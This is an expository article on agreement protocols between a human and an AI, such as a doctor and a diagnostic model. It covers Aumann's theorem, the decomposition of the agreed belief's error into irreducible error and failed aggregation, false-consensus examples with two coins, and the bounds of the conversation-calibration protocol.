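# Agreed belief, pooled-evidence belief and the actual outcome: what human-AI consensus guarantees

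## The three targets and how their errors add up

An agreement protocol is a way for two parties with different evidence on the same question to reach a shared estimate. One party states a probability, the other revises its own in response and states the result, and they continue until the numbers match or nearly match. Economists have studied such exchanges between ideally rational people since the 1970s. Computer scientists have since adapted the mathematics to a person working with an AI system, hoping that the two will end with a better estimate than either had at the start.

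A human and an AI can agree and still be wrong for two reasons. Their agreed belief may leave out evidence that one of them held, or it may reflect all their evidence when that evidence isn't enough to settle the question. Telling these cases apart requires a separate standard for each, but the literature often uses the same words for both.

### One patient, two sets of evidence

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a doctor who uses a predictive model. Each has evidence the other lacks. The model's training data cover far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode for a model, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

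Suppose the question is whether the patient has a certain disease. The outcome, or ground truth, is Y, which equals 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Neither party sees Y while they talk. Each starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence on this patient. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on the evidence, and the resulting probability is its posterior. If both parties start with the same probabilities, they have a common prior.

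The agreed belief, a, is the estimate at which the two parties stop exchanging views (or the pair of nearly equal estimates, if they settle for approximate agreement). The pooled-information posterior, M, is what either party would believe after updating on all the evidence the two hold between them. That is, M = E[Y | both parties' evidence], where E is the expected value and Y is the actual outcome. If Y is either 0 or 1, M is the probability that Y = 1 given that evidence. An exchange therefore has three targets: the parties agree, a equals M, and a is close to Y.

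The usual measure of distance is squared error. If a doctor gives a patient a 0.9 probability of being ill, the error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0.81 if the patient turns out to be healthy. Someone who always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whatever the outcome.

Calibration is a different test. An estimator is calibrated if the event happens in a share p of the cases to which it gives probability p. To show the difference, we can adapt an example from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), replacing its four abstract states with four types of patient at a small clinic. The types are equally common, and types 1 and 4 have the disease. The doctor's examination can only separate types 1 and 2 from types 3 and 4, while the model's data can only separate type 4 from the rest. The doctor's posterior is therefore 1/2 for every patient, and the model's is 1 for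 type 4 and 1/3 for everyone else.

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Half of the doctor's patients are ill, and so is one in three of those to whom the model gives 1/3. Yet they differ on every patient, and the doctor's number carries no information about who is ill. Their calibration follows from a 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid, cited by Collina and colleagues, that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct prior is calibrated. Their average squared errors differ, at 1/4 for the doctor and 1/6 for the model. The pooled-information posterior, which is 1/2 for types 1 and 2, 0 for type 3 and 1 for type 4, would reduce the error to 1/8.

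### Why rational parties end in agreement

The founding result is a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if they rest on entirely different evidence.

The most important term here is "common knowledge". An event is common knowledge if both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. (In this theory, knowing something only means having evidence that rules out every alternative, so the word applies to a program as well as a person.) Two parties can know each other's numbers and still disagree, as the clinic example shows. If the patient is of type 1, the examination narrows the possibilities to types 1 and 2. The model's output is 1/3 for both, so the doctor knows the model's number. The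 doctor's number is 1/2 for every patient, so the model knows that too. Their numbers differ, though neither has made a mistake. The numbers are not common knowledge, because the model does not know that the doctor knows its output. Its data leave open that the patient is of type 3, in which case the doctor would be unsure whether the output was 1/3 or 1.

The proof starts from the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the two parties. The doctor's evidence divides this set into cells, and since the doctor's posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every cell. The share of ill patients in the whole set therefore equals the doctor's posterior. The model's evidence divides the same set into different cells, and by the same reasoning the share of ill patients equals the model's posterior. The set has only one share of ill patients, so the two posteriors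 are equal. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place.

The assumptions are less trivial. Aumann defended the common prior with the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing. He replied that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. The theorem also allows the common prior to be wrong.

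Aumann's theorem shows that a conversation would have to end in agreement, but not that it would get there. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that it does if the two parties have a common prior and the number of possible states of the world is finite. When they take turns announcing their posteriors and revise after each announcement, they reach the same posterior after finitely many steps.

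In the clinic, suppose the patient is still of type 1. The doctor announces 1/2, and nobody learns anything from it. The model outputs 1/3, which rules out type 4, but the examination had already ruled that out, so the doctor repeats 1/2. The repetition is informative because, with a type 3 patient, the doctor would have used the model's 1/3 to rule out type 4 and would have dropped to 0. The repeated 1/2 therefore rules out type 3, and the model's estimate rises to 1/2. They now agree, in this instance on M.

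In general, too, every informative announcement rules out some possibilities. A finite list of possibilities can't shrink forever, so eventually announcements reveal nothing new. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n, there is a case in which the two parties repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at the last. Two equal announcements in a row also don't prove that the parties have finished learning from each other. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) constructs a perfectly rational conversation in which the parties each announce 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. The protocol that Collina and colleagues propose ends the conversation at ε-agreement, as soon as two successive estimates lie within a small distance ε of each other. Applied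 to that conversation, this rule would have fixed the agreed belief at 1/4.

A bare probability also conveys only part of the evidence behind it. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone who has tossed once and seen heads gives 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears only "2/3" cannot tell how much evidence is behind it, or how much weight to give it. Two parties who exchange only such numbers may settle on a probability that differs from the pooled-information posterior.

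### The error identity

How much this costs has an exact answer. Split the gap between outcome and agreed belief at M:

Y − a = (Y − M) + (M − a).

Square both sides and take the average over patients. This gives the two squared terms and a cross term, 2(Y − M)(M − a). Now hold fixed everything that both parties have observed. M is then a fixed number, and so is a, while Y − M averages to zero, because M is by definition the average of Y given that evidence. The cross term vanishes, which leaves

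E[(Y − a)²] = E[(Y − M)²] + E[(M − a)²].

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which remains even when the parties use all their evidence perfectly. The second is the error from evidence that the agreed belief doesn't incorporate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) calls the general form of this identity the Pythagorean theorem, since Y − M and M − a are geometrically the two perpendicular sides of a right triangle.

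The derivation assumes two things. First, the prior is correct, so the average used to compute M is also the average over real patients. Second, a depends only on the joint evidence. If the doctor had overheard the biopsy result and let it influence the estimate, a could be more accurate than M, and the identity would fail.

This numerical example adapts a coin-flipping example to the clinic. The original comes from a review on the forum LessWrong of the 1982 paper *We Can't Disagree Forever*, and the review has the same title. Half of the patients have the disease. Two laboratory tests are each correct nine times in ten, with independent errors. The doctor sees the result of one test, chosen at random, and the model receives the result of one test, also chosen at random. Each has a record of which test it got, but not of which the other got. Both results are positive.

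The doctor announces 90%. This implies that the doctor saw a positive result, but it may have been the same one the model already had. Weighing the two possibilities, the model raises its estimate to about 94%. The doctor can reason the same way and also reaches 94%, and the conversation stops there. Had they compared records, they would have learned whether they had one positive result between them, which makes M 90%, or two, which makes it about 99%.

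Among patients for whom both parties see a positive result, the terms come out as follows:

0.0568 = 0.0549 + 0.0019.

Only about 3% of the error comes from the failure to pool evidence. The rest comes from the real doubt that two tests of this quality leave about who is ill, which conversation cannot reduce. In the four-type clinic, the second term is zero once the parties have talked, but an error of 1/8 remains.

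These are averages, and for a single patient the agreed belief can have a smaller error than the pooled-information posterior, M. Suppose the two parties saw different tests, both positive, and the patient is healthy. The agreed 94% then has a squared error of about 0.88, while M, which is more confident, has an error of 0.98. M is the best estimate the joint evidence allows in the sense that its average squared error is lowest over many such patients.

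Nobody can compute M in a real hospital, but the hospital does find out Y for many patients, so it can use the identity to compare two protocols. If both are run on the same patients with the same evidence, the first term is the same for each, and the difference in their outcome errors equals the difference in how much each failed to aggregate. The hospital can't tell from outcomes alone how much of a single protocol's error is due to failed aggregation. An average error of 0.06 could come from weak evidence perfectly pooled, or from strong evidence that the parties largely wasted.

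### What "accuracy" is closeness to

The titles of papers in this field need to be read with care. Frongillo and colleagues call an estimate accurate if its expected squared distance from M is small. They sometimes call M the "truth" because, they write, the parties cannot hope for a better estimate of Y. Their main result is that agreement implies accuracy if the parties' evidence is substitutable (roughly, if each party's evidence is worth less once the other's is known). This theorem concerns only the second term of the identity.

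An extreme case shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that neither the doctor nor the model has any evidence that bears on the disease, and that half of all patients have it. Both say 1/2, M is 1/2, and the substitutes condition holds trivially because their evidence has no value, alone or combined. The pair is perfectly accurate by Frongillo and colleagues' definition, but predicts the disease no better than someone who has never met the patient. The theorem is correct and the definition is sensible for their purpose, but a hospital manager who reads "agreement implies accuracy" will probably think it means that the predictions are close to the actual outcomes.

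Other papers define accuracy differently. Collina and colleagues measure it by squared error against Y, the label that the parties eventually observe. In *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), where the estimates are yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy is the probability that the verdict matches the outcome. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, have a proposition headed "Agreement Does Not Imply Accuracy". It concerns the expected payoff of an action that the parties agree on and does not assume that their evidence is substitutable, so it does not contradict Frongillo and colleagues.

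In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) ask first whether the parties will agree, and then whether the agreement will aggregate their information, meaning that the agreed belief a equals or nearly equals the pooled-evidence belief M. They call agreement that fails to do this false consensus. Whether a consensus is false in this sense does not determine whether it matches the actual outcome.

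Each of the following cases covers one kind of exchange and examines how far the agreed belief a is from the pooled-information posterior M, and how far both are from the outcome Y. The cases also examine which added assumptions bring a closer to M, and what gap remains between M and Y when those assumptions hold.

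## Two coins: agreement from the start with nothing learned

Two fair coins can produce perfect agreement that uses none of the evidence. A person knows only the result of tossing one coin, and a model receives only the result of tossing the other. The outcome Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or").

| | Model's coin: heads | Model's coin: tails |
|---|---|---|
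| **Person's coin: heads** | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| **Person's coin: tails** | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

The person's coin picks a row of the table and the model's coin picks a column. Every row and every column contains one 0 and one 1, so both parties give Y = 1 a probability of 1/2, whatever they see. They agree before either has announced anything. Yet anyone who saw both coins would know Y, so the pooled-information posterior M is always 0 or 1. The squared error is 0.25 for the agreed belief and 0 for M. Kong and Schoenebeck use this case as their example of false consensus.

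Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, measure each coin's value by how much it reduces the expected squared error. Either coin alone has a value of 0, and the two together have a value of 1/4. The coins are informational complements, meaning that each is more valuable once the other is known. At the opposite extreme, both parties see the same coin and Y equals its result, so the second party's evidence adds nothing to the first party's.

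### Why more rounds do not help

In the four-type clinic, the doctor's repeated 1/2 was informative because the doctor would have changed it to 0 for a type 3 patient. With the coins, the person announces 1/2 after either heads or tails, so the announcement doesn't reveal which one the person saw. The model's reply is equally uninformative, so after a thousand rounds both parties still have only the evidence they started with.

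Bedaywi and colleagues study parties that report which action they expect to be best. They call an agreement lasting if running the protocol forever could never change the reports. Waiting for lasting agreement would have kept the two parties in the previous section from stopping at 1/4 just before they moved to 3/4. It doesn't help with the two coins, because the first agreement there is already lasting.

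Both parties update perfectly, and both are calibrated because Y = 1 in half of all cases, so the problem isn't poor reasoning. Paying them for accuracy wouldn't necessarily help. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) analyses markets in which traders earn money by moving a shared prediction closer to the true value. It shows that when the traders' evidence is like the two coins, the market has an equilibrium in which they all repeat the same prediction forever, because no trader can expect to profit from changing it.

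The person could end the impasse by telling the model "heads". In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis distinguished this kind of direct communication from indirect communication. In direct communication, the parties exchange their evidence and end at M. In indirect communication, they exchange only posteriors, and each has to infer the other's evidence from the other's posterior. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis write in their abstract that common knowledge of the posteriors "does not necessarily lead agents to the posterior" that direct exchange would have produced.

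Their example, which Ostrovsky reproduces, has the same structure as the coin table but different labels. There are four equally likely states, and an asset is worth 1 in states A and D and −1 in B and C. One trader knows only whether the state is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D, and the other knows only whether it is in the pair A and C or the pair B and D. Both traders' expected value for the asset is always 0, although they know it is never worth 0. Likewise, the person and the model can both work out that M is never 1/2. They can know that their consensus is false and still be unable to correct it by exchanging honest estimates.

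They could get around this with a code. Arranging in advance that 0.51 means heads and 0.49 means tails would raise the expected squared error of the person's announcement by only 0.0001, and the model could then predict Y perfectly. But the announcement would then be a coded message rather than an estimate.

### A noisy outcome

With perfect coins, M always equals Y, so the example can't show the difference between the best estimate and the outcome. To separate them, suppose that a random error reverses Y in 10% of cases. If the coins differ, Y is now 1 with probability 0.9, and if they match, with probability 0.1. The parties still agree on 1/2. Someone who saw both coins would answer 0.9 or 0.1, and would have an average squared error of

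0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

No amount of pooling removes this error, because the coins carry no information about the reversals. The error identity from the previous section becomes

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16,

where 0.09 is irreducible and 0.16 is the cost of failing to combine the coins.

More generally, if the error reverses Y with probability q, the irreducible part is q(1 − q) and the loss from failed aggregation is (1/2 − q)². These add up to 1/4 for every q, from q = 0, where the two coins together determine Y, to q = 1/2, where they give no information about it.

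### Agreement at 90%

A consensus of 1/2 at least looks like ignorance, but parties can also be confident, calibrated and in agreement while leaving decisive evidence unused. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their 2021 paper.

Both parties see the result of the same fair coin flip. Each also receives a private bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and differ 90% of the time if it lands tails. Y is 1 if the bits differ.

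Suppose the coin lands heads and the person's bit is 1. The model's bit then has a 10% chance of being 0, so the person gives Y = 1 a probability of 10%. The person would give the same estimate if their bit were 0, and the model's estimate is also 10% whichever bit it has. After tails, both estimates are 90%. The parties therefore agree immediately, and their announcements reveal only the coin, which both have already seen.

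Their estimates are calibrated, because Y = 1 in 10% of the cases where they say 10% and in 90% of the cases where they say 90%. They also meet the stricter condition of conversation calibration (calibration within each group of cases where the other party's last message was the same), because both parties always give the same number. If they act on the likelier answer, they are wrong 10% of the time, but they would never be wrong if they compared their private bits.

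| Case | Agreed belief | Pooled-information posterior | Outcome error | Irreducible | From failed aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two coins, 10% noise | 1/2 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Shared coin, private bits | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0 or 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

The agreed belief in the last row has the same values as the pooled-information posterior in the second row, and the same error of 0.09. With noisy coins, an estimate of 90% is the best anyone could do with the evidence, but with the shared coin it is a false consensus. A hospital's records would show the same estimates and outcomes in both cases, so to tell them apart the hospital would have to know what evidence the parties had and test whether combining it gives better predictions.

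The shared coin also makes the evidence look less complementary than it is. One party's evidence reduces the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. Adding the other party's evidence gains a further 0.09, which is less than the first gain, as one would expect of substitutes. But the first gain comes entirely from the coin. Once the coin is known, neither private bit reduces the error alone, while the two together reduce it by 0.09. Frongillo and colleagues include the example to show that diminishing returns overall are not enough for their theorem, which also requires diminishing returns after any partial disclosure.

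In a clinic, the coin could be a chart that both the doctor and the model have read and that makes a diagnosis 90% likely. The private bits would be a finding from the doctor's examination and a pattern in the model's data, which are informative only when combined. The model's 90% may reassure the doctor, but it comes from the same chart as the doctor's own estimate.

### Are such cases contrived?

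Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis called such examples rare. They wrote that, with probability 1, the exchange takes the parties in one step to the result they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. Intuitively, if the prior probabilities are picked at random, two different pieces of evidence will almost never lead to the same estimate, so a party can infer the evidence behind the other's estimate.

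Suppose the coins are slightly biased, and both land heads 51% of the time. A person who sees heads announces 49%, and one who sees tails announces 51%. The model can tell from the announcement which side the person saw, and so determine Y. Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, proves a similar result for a market in which each participant holds one bit and everyone sees only the average bid. The price in that market never moves with two fair coins, but reaches the true value if the coins share any bias.

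This escape depends on exact numbers. If the parties round to the nearest 5%, both answer 50% and learn nothing. The same can happen in a protocol that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2005 to keep messages short. As Frongillo and colleagues describe it, each party reports only whether its estimate is "low", "medium" or "high" compared with that of an outsider who has followed the conversation but has no private evidence. With a tolerance ε of 0.05, an estimate counts as medium if it lies within 0.0125 of the outsider's. For the 51% coins the outsider's estimate is 49.98%, so both parties report "medium" whatever they have seen. The same problem would arise with a doctor who says 49% but could as easily have said 51% on another day. The probability-1 result is correct for ideal reasoners who report to unlimited precision, but it is weak evidence that false consensus is rare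 among people and models that report less precisely.

Ostrovsky also objects to treating the example as a special case. He points out that if the asset's payoffs change slightly, the traders still get stuck under some set of prior probabilities. This is compatible with the 1982 result, which implies that traders with a randomly chosen prior would almost certainly not get stuck.

For some questions, the price reaches the right answer under every possible prior. Ueda restates a theorem by Feigenbaum and colleagues that identifies these questions for the same kind of market, in which the participants' bits together determine a yes-or-no answer. They are exactly the questions whose answer is a weighted threshold function of the bits. Each bit has a weight, and the answer is yes when the total passes a cutoff, as in "ill if at least two of these three signs are present". Of the 16 possible yes-or-no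 rules for two bits, 14 have this form. The exceptions are "the bits differ" and "the bits match".

This matters for the most familiar kind of complementary evidence in medicine, a symptom that is significant only in combination with a lab value. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when the symptom and an abnormal lab value are both present, and each occurs independently in half of patients. A doctor who finds the symptom estimates a probability of 1/2, and one who doesn't estimates 0, so a model with the lab value can infer the doctor's finding from the estimate and determine whether the patient has the disease. The evidence is still complementary because the second finding reduces the expected squared error by 0.125, more than the first finding's 0.0625. Complementary evidence leads to a two-coin impasse only when each finding leaves the estimate unchanged, on average over what the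 other party might have seen.

Thyroid tests come closer to that. The pituitary gland releases TSH, a hormone that makes the thyroid produce another hormone, thyroxine. The two levels usually move in opposite directions when the thyroid is diseased and tend to move together when the pituitary is at fault, so whether the two results match is a rough guide to which gland is at fault. Pituitary causes are much rarer, so a doctor who has only the thyroxine result and a model that has only the TSH result would both give a pituitary cause a low probability, whether their own result was high or low. Their estimates might differ slightly between high and low results, but rounding could easily hide this. The two results together could make a pituitary cause far more likely.

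An engineer can reproduce the two coins exactly by splitting a secret key between two holders. The first share is a random string of bits, and the second is that string combined with the key by XOR. Either share alone looks like a series of fair coin tosses, but together they give the key. The perfect balance is deliberate, so an argument about randomly chosen priors does not apply.

Agents can still convey evidence that is uninformative on its own by exchanging estimates, if something else starts the conversation. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) study such a task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. In a three-step version, one agent holds the first and third of three bits, each +1 or −1, and the other agent holds the second. The probability that Y = 1 starts at 0.5. It moves up or down by 0.20 according to the first bit, by 0.15 according to the product of the first two, and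 by 0.10 according to the product of all three.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. The first agent announces 0.70, which reveals the first bit. The second agent can now use its own bit, which was useless before, and announces 0.55. This reveals the product of the first two bits, and the first agent uses the third bit to reach 0.45, which is M. Over many such cases, the expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.1775, and the remaining error is irreducible. Without the 0.20 adjustment, the first agent would announce 0.50 whatever its bits were, and the exchange would stall as it does with the two coins.

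Shi and colleagues argue that many multi-step reasoning problems form chains of this kind, in which each new fact builds on an intermediate result. If they are right and the agents report their probabilities accurately, complementary evidence will often be less of an obstacle than the two coins suggest. But neither their theorem nor the 1982 result measures how often the evidence of real doctors and models is balanced closely enough to stall an exchange.

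## A doctor and a diagnostic model that talk until they agree

Real doctors do not compute posteriors from a prior they share with a piece of software. Collina and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that both parties reason by Bayes' rule and require only that each be calibrated in a particular way. They find that agreement comes just as fast as in the classical result. Their theorem does not address whether the parties pool their evidence.

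### One patient a day

In their protocol, the doctor and the model see one patient a day. The model receives its data on the patient and the doctor carries out an examination, and neither sees the other's evidence. The day then runs as follows:

1. The model gives a probability that the patient has the disease.
2. The doctor sees this number and replies with another.
3. They continue in turn. Each can use its own evidence, everything said that day and the record of earlier days.
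4. When two successive numbers differ by less than ε, the conversation ends and the last number stands as the agreed belief.
5. Both parties learn the outcome Y and move on to the next patient.

The last step replaces the prior because the parties find out every day who was ill, so they can correct their numbers from experience without knowing in advance how common anything is. The theorem also requires no assumptions about how patients arrive. It holds if the mix changes from month to month, and even if an adversary picks each case after watching all the earlier conversations.

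The paper extends the scheme to several outcomes at once, to more than two parties, and to parties who exchange recommended actions, but the reasoning is easiest to follow with single probabilities.

### Conversation calibration

Take all the days on which the conversation reaches round k, and sort them by two numbers: the other party's last message and the speaker's new prediction. The speaker is conversation-calibrated if, in every group, the average outcome equals the new prediction. If p_k is the prediction in round k, then for every round after the first

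E[Y | p_k, p_{k−1}] = p_k.

Suppose that on 100 days the model opened with 0.3 and the doctor replied 0.6. The condition requires 60 of those patients to be ill. If only 45 were, the doctor would fail the condition, even if 60% of all the patients the doctor gave 0.6 were ill across all opening numbers. The model's opening number does not have to meet any condition.

Conversation calibration requires much less than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's estimate has to be right on average given all the evidence they have seen and the entire conversation so far. If the parties round their numbers to ten possible values, there are ten billion possible ten-round conversations. Conversation calibration depends only on the last two numbers, so in round ten the estimates have to be right on average in only 100 groups.

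Real records never match exactly, so the formal definition allows some error. It sorts the other party's last message into intervals and measures, within each interval, how far the speaker's predictions are from the nearest perfectly calibrated set of predictions.

A program can meet this condition whatever the other party does. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm, Converse, that wraps around any existing model. In round 1 it passes on the model's prediction. From round 3 onwards it chooses its reply from a tally of past outcomes, kept separately for each round and each interval of the doctor's last number, without using the current patient's data. If 70% of the past patients to whom the doctor gave about 0.9 turned out to be ill, the reply will be about 0.7.

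That correction is useful when the doctor is overconfident. But if the doctor is already conversation-calibrated and the patient population is stable, the tally will show roughly the number the doctor has just given. After enough days, the algorithm will mostly repeat that number and end the conversation. It meets the condition without using the patient's data a second time.

### Why the conversation has to end

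If 60 of the 100 patients for whom the model predicted 0.3 and the doctor 0.6 are ill, as the condition requires, the model's average squared error on this group is 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33. The doctor's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The error falls by 0.09, the square of the change from 0.3 to 0.6.

This holds for any two numbers. In a group where the average outcome is v, giving every patient some other number x costs an extra (x − v)², by the same algebra as the error identity, with v in place of M. Conversation calibration ensures that the new prediction is v. Replacing the old number v′ with v therefore lowers the group's average error by exactly (v − v′)². Averaging over all the groups gives

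E[(Y − p_{k−1})²] − E[(Y − p_k)²] = E[(p_k − p_{k−1})²].

On days when the conversation has already ended, the agreed number stays as it is and adds nothing to either side.

Now suppose that after some round the two latest numbers still differ by at least ε on a share δ of days. The average squared change in that round was at least δε², so the average error fell by at least that much. The average error is always between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds. By then the parties have reached ε-agreement on at least a share 1 − δ of days.

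The four-type clinic from the first section can serve as a check, because Bayesians with a correct prior are conversation-calibrated. The model goes first and gives 1 for type 4 and 1/3 for the other types, with an average squared error of 1/6. The doctor combines this with the examination and replies 1/2 for types 1 and 2, 0 for type 3 and 1 for type 4, which lowers the average squared error by 1/24, to 1/8. The squared changes for the four types are 1/36, 1/36, 1/9 and 0, and their average is also 1/24. In round 3 the model repeats the doctor's number, so the two agree.

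### A thousand rounds

Suppose a hospital wants the doctor and the model to end within 0.1 of each other on 90% of days. Then ε and δ are both 0.1, and the bound is 1/(0.1² × 0.1) = 1,000 rounds. At ten seconds a round, that would take nearly three hours.

Most conversations should be far shorter. If the model's opening number is calibrated, its average error is at most 1/4, which reduces the bound to 250. The error also can't fall below the irreducible part. In the clinic above, it could therefore fall by only 1/24, which allows at most 41 rounds at these settings, and the conversation took three. For a hospital that accepted a gap of 0.25 on three days out of four, the bound would be 64.

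The number of patients is a bigger problem. The figure of 1,000 assumes perfect calibration, which nobody achieves on a finite record. Theorem 3.1 gives the bound as 1/(ε²δ − β(T)), where β(T) allows for calibration errors and shrinks as the number of days T grows. When β(T) falls to half of ε²δ, the bound is 2,000 rounds. At the calibration rate used for Converse, the proof guarantees this after (24/(δε²))³ days, which for ε = δ = 0.1 is about 14 trillion patients. Without the constant 24, it is still a billion. That many patients are sufficient but not necessary, so a real pair might do well much sooner. Still, no hospital could rely on the theorem at this precision.

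*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that people are typically not good at giving calibrated confidence statements, and it designs its analysis not to need them. Conversation calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. When a doctor says 70%, the outcome has to occur about 70% of the time whichever number the model gave just before, and the same has to hold in every later round. Collina and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how close doctors come to meeting this condition.

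If the doctor is not calibrated, the conversation may never end. Suppose 30% of patients are ill and the model predicts 0.3, but the doctor always replies 0.6. The doctor's reply raises the average squared error by 0.09. The model has learned that only 30% of patients are ill when the doctor says 0.6, so it returns to 0.3 and lowers the error by the same amount. They can repeat this indefinitely. The model's calibration ensures only that its own revisions do not increase the error on average.

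A hospital could avoid this problem by running Converse on the doctor's side as well. The paper uses this arrangement to show that the scheme is computationally feasible. But the doctor would then supply only an opening judgment, and a program would carry on the rest of the conversation from its tallies.

### The bound for ideal reasoners, and a single patient

The bound of 1/(δε²) is older than the calibration version. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson proved that two Bayesians with a common prior need at most that many messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend on how much evidence they have, so it is the same whether a doctor and a model have ten facts each or a million.

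The two proofs are closely related. Aaronson tracks the average square of the estimates, which rises with each message by the mean squared change and cannot exceed 1. For a calibrated estimate, the average squared error equals E[Y²] minus the average square of the estimate, so any rise in the average square lowers the average squared error by the same amount.

Aaronson also showed that the bound is nearly tight for parties who announce their estimates in turn. He built a case in which each announcement reveals one bit, which makes one of the other party's bits informative, so each resolved disagreement leads to another. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 1/2, each party holds about 960 bits and the exchange takes about 1,900 messages. He then gave another protocol that reaches agreement in the same case after two messages, with each party sending about 11 of its bits with random noise added. The parties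 agree sooner because they tell each other less, and almost all of their evidence stays out of the agreed estimate.

That outcome is acceptable in Aaronson's paper because he only asks how soon the parties agree with each other. He writes that whether they agree with external reality is "irrelevant" to his analysis. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question his result leaves open is under what circumstances the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

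The two results also use δ differently. In Aaronson's, δ is a probability under the parties' shared prior. He points out that if that prior is wrong, the result shows only that both parties enter the conversation expecting to agree. In Collina and colleagues' theorem, δ is a share of actual days, so it does not depend on a prior, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular patient. If 5% of patients have a rare form of the disease, they could all fall on the 10% of days without quick agreement.

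To get from many days to a single conversation, Collina and colleagues bring back the Bayesian assumptions. They first show that a Bayesian with a correct prior is conversation-calibrated in the long run, whatever the other party does. Suppose a Bayesian doctor announces 0.7, and someone then redraws the patient's outcome with a 70% chance of illness. The redraw does not change how likely each combination of conversation and outcome is, because 0.7 was already the chance of illness given everything the doctor had seen. In the redrawn version, the doctor always announces the true chance just before the draw, so over many days the frequency of illness must match the announced chances.

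Next, suppose that each day's patient is an independent draw from the same population. Two Bayesians who know the prior have nothing to learn from earlier days, so the length of the conversation has the same distribution every day. If at most a share δ of days have long conversations, the chance of a long conversation on the first day is at most δ. The later days can be hypothetical, so the proof can use as many as it needs without requiring trillions of actual patients. The bound for one conversation is 3/(ε²δ), or 3,000 rounds in the hospital's case. The factor of 3 comes from dividing the permitted failure probability among three things that could go wrong.

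### What the doctor and the model gain

Besides fast agreement, Theorem 3.1 promises a gain in accuracy. Take any round k that at least a share δ of conversations reach. The average squared error at that point, counting the agreed number on days that ended earlier, is at most

(the smaller of the two parties' first errors) − k(ε²δ − β(T)).

With ε = δ = 0.1 and negligible calibration error, each round reduces the average squared error by 0.001, so if a tenth of conversations last 100 rounds, the error has fallen by about 0.1. The factor k is slightly too large, since at k = 2 the formula would require the doctor's first number to be more accurate than itself. Counting only the revisions that the proof covers gives k − 2 steps from the model's first number and k − 3 from the doctor's. The informal summary in the paper's introduction is further off, because it makes the gain proportional to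 1/(δε²), which is 1,000 here, although an average squared error can't exceed 1.

The gain comes entirely from the initial disagreement between the doctor and the model. If their estimates are close from the start, the theorem guarantees only that the agreed estimate is no worse than either of them.

It also matters that the doctor gives a first number only after hearing the model's estimate. Suppose the examination reveals with certainty who is ill, while the model has no useful data and estimates 1/2 for everyone. Alone, the doctor would make no errors. But if the doctor defers to the model and also says 1/2, and half of the patients are ill, both are conversation-calibrated and agree at once, with an error of 0.25. The paper's abstract describes the resulting predictions as "more accurate than any single party's alone". The theorem does not support this claim for a doctor whose unaided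 judgment would have been better than the first reply. Except where there is nothing to gain, the claim does hold for a Bayesian doctor, who on average loses nothing by hearing another opinion.

### Saying 1/2 every day

In the two-coin case, both parties say 1/2 every day and the conversation ends in round 2. All the days therefore fall into one group, and Y = 1 on half of them, so both parties are conversation-calibrated. A stricter test that used the whole conversation, or grouped the days by one party's coin, would also find no error. The estimates fail only if the test groups the days by both coins at once.

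The parties can agree on a poor prediction even without complementary evidence. In the four-type clinic, where half of the patients are ill, the doctor and the model could both ignore what they know and say 1/2 for everyone. They would pass the conversation-calibration test with an error of 1/4, whereas talking honestly would have reduced the error to 1/8. Aaronson saw the same problem in his setting, where agents who ignore their evidence and say 1/2 agree before exchanging any messages. He concluded that agreement is only interesting if the parties have made some "good-faith effort" to reason as Bayesians would, which conversation calibration doesn't require.

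A few months later, the same four researchers and two more acknowledged this limitation in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). They write that the earlier work "says nothing about information aggregation", and use the two-coin example to show how agreement differs from aggregation. They propose a stronger condition, which also requires each party's predictions to do about as well as a chosen set of rules based on that party's own evidence.

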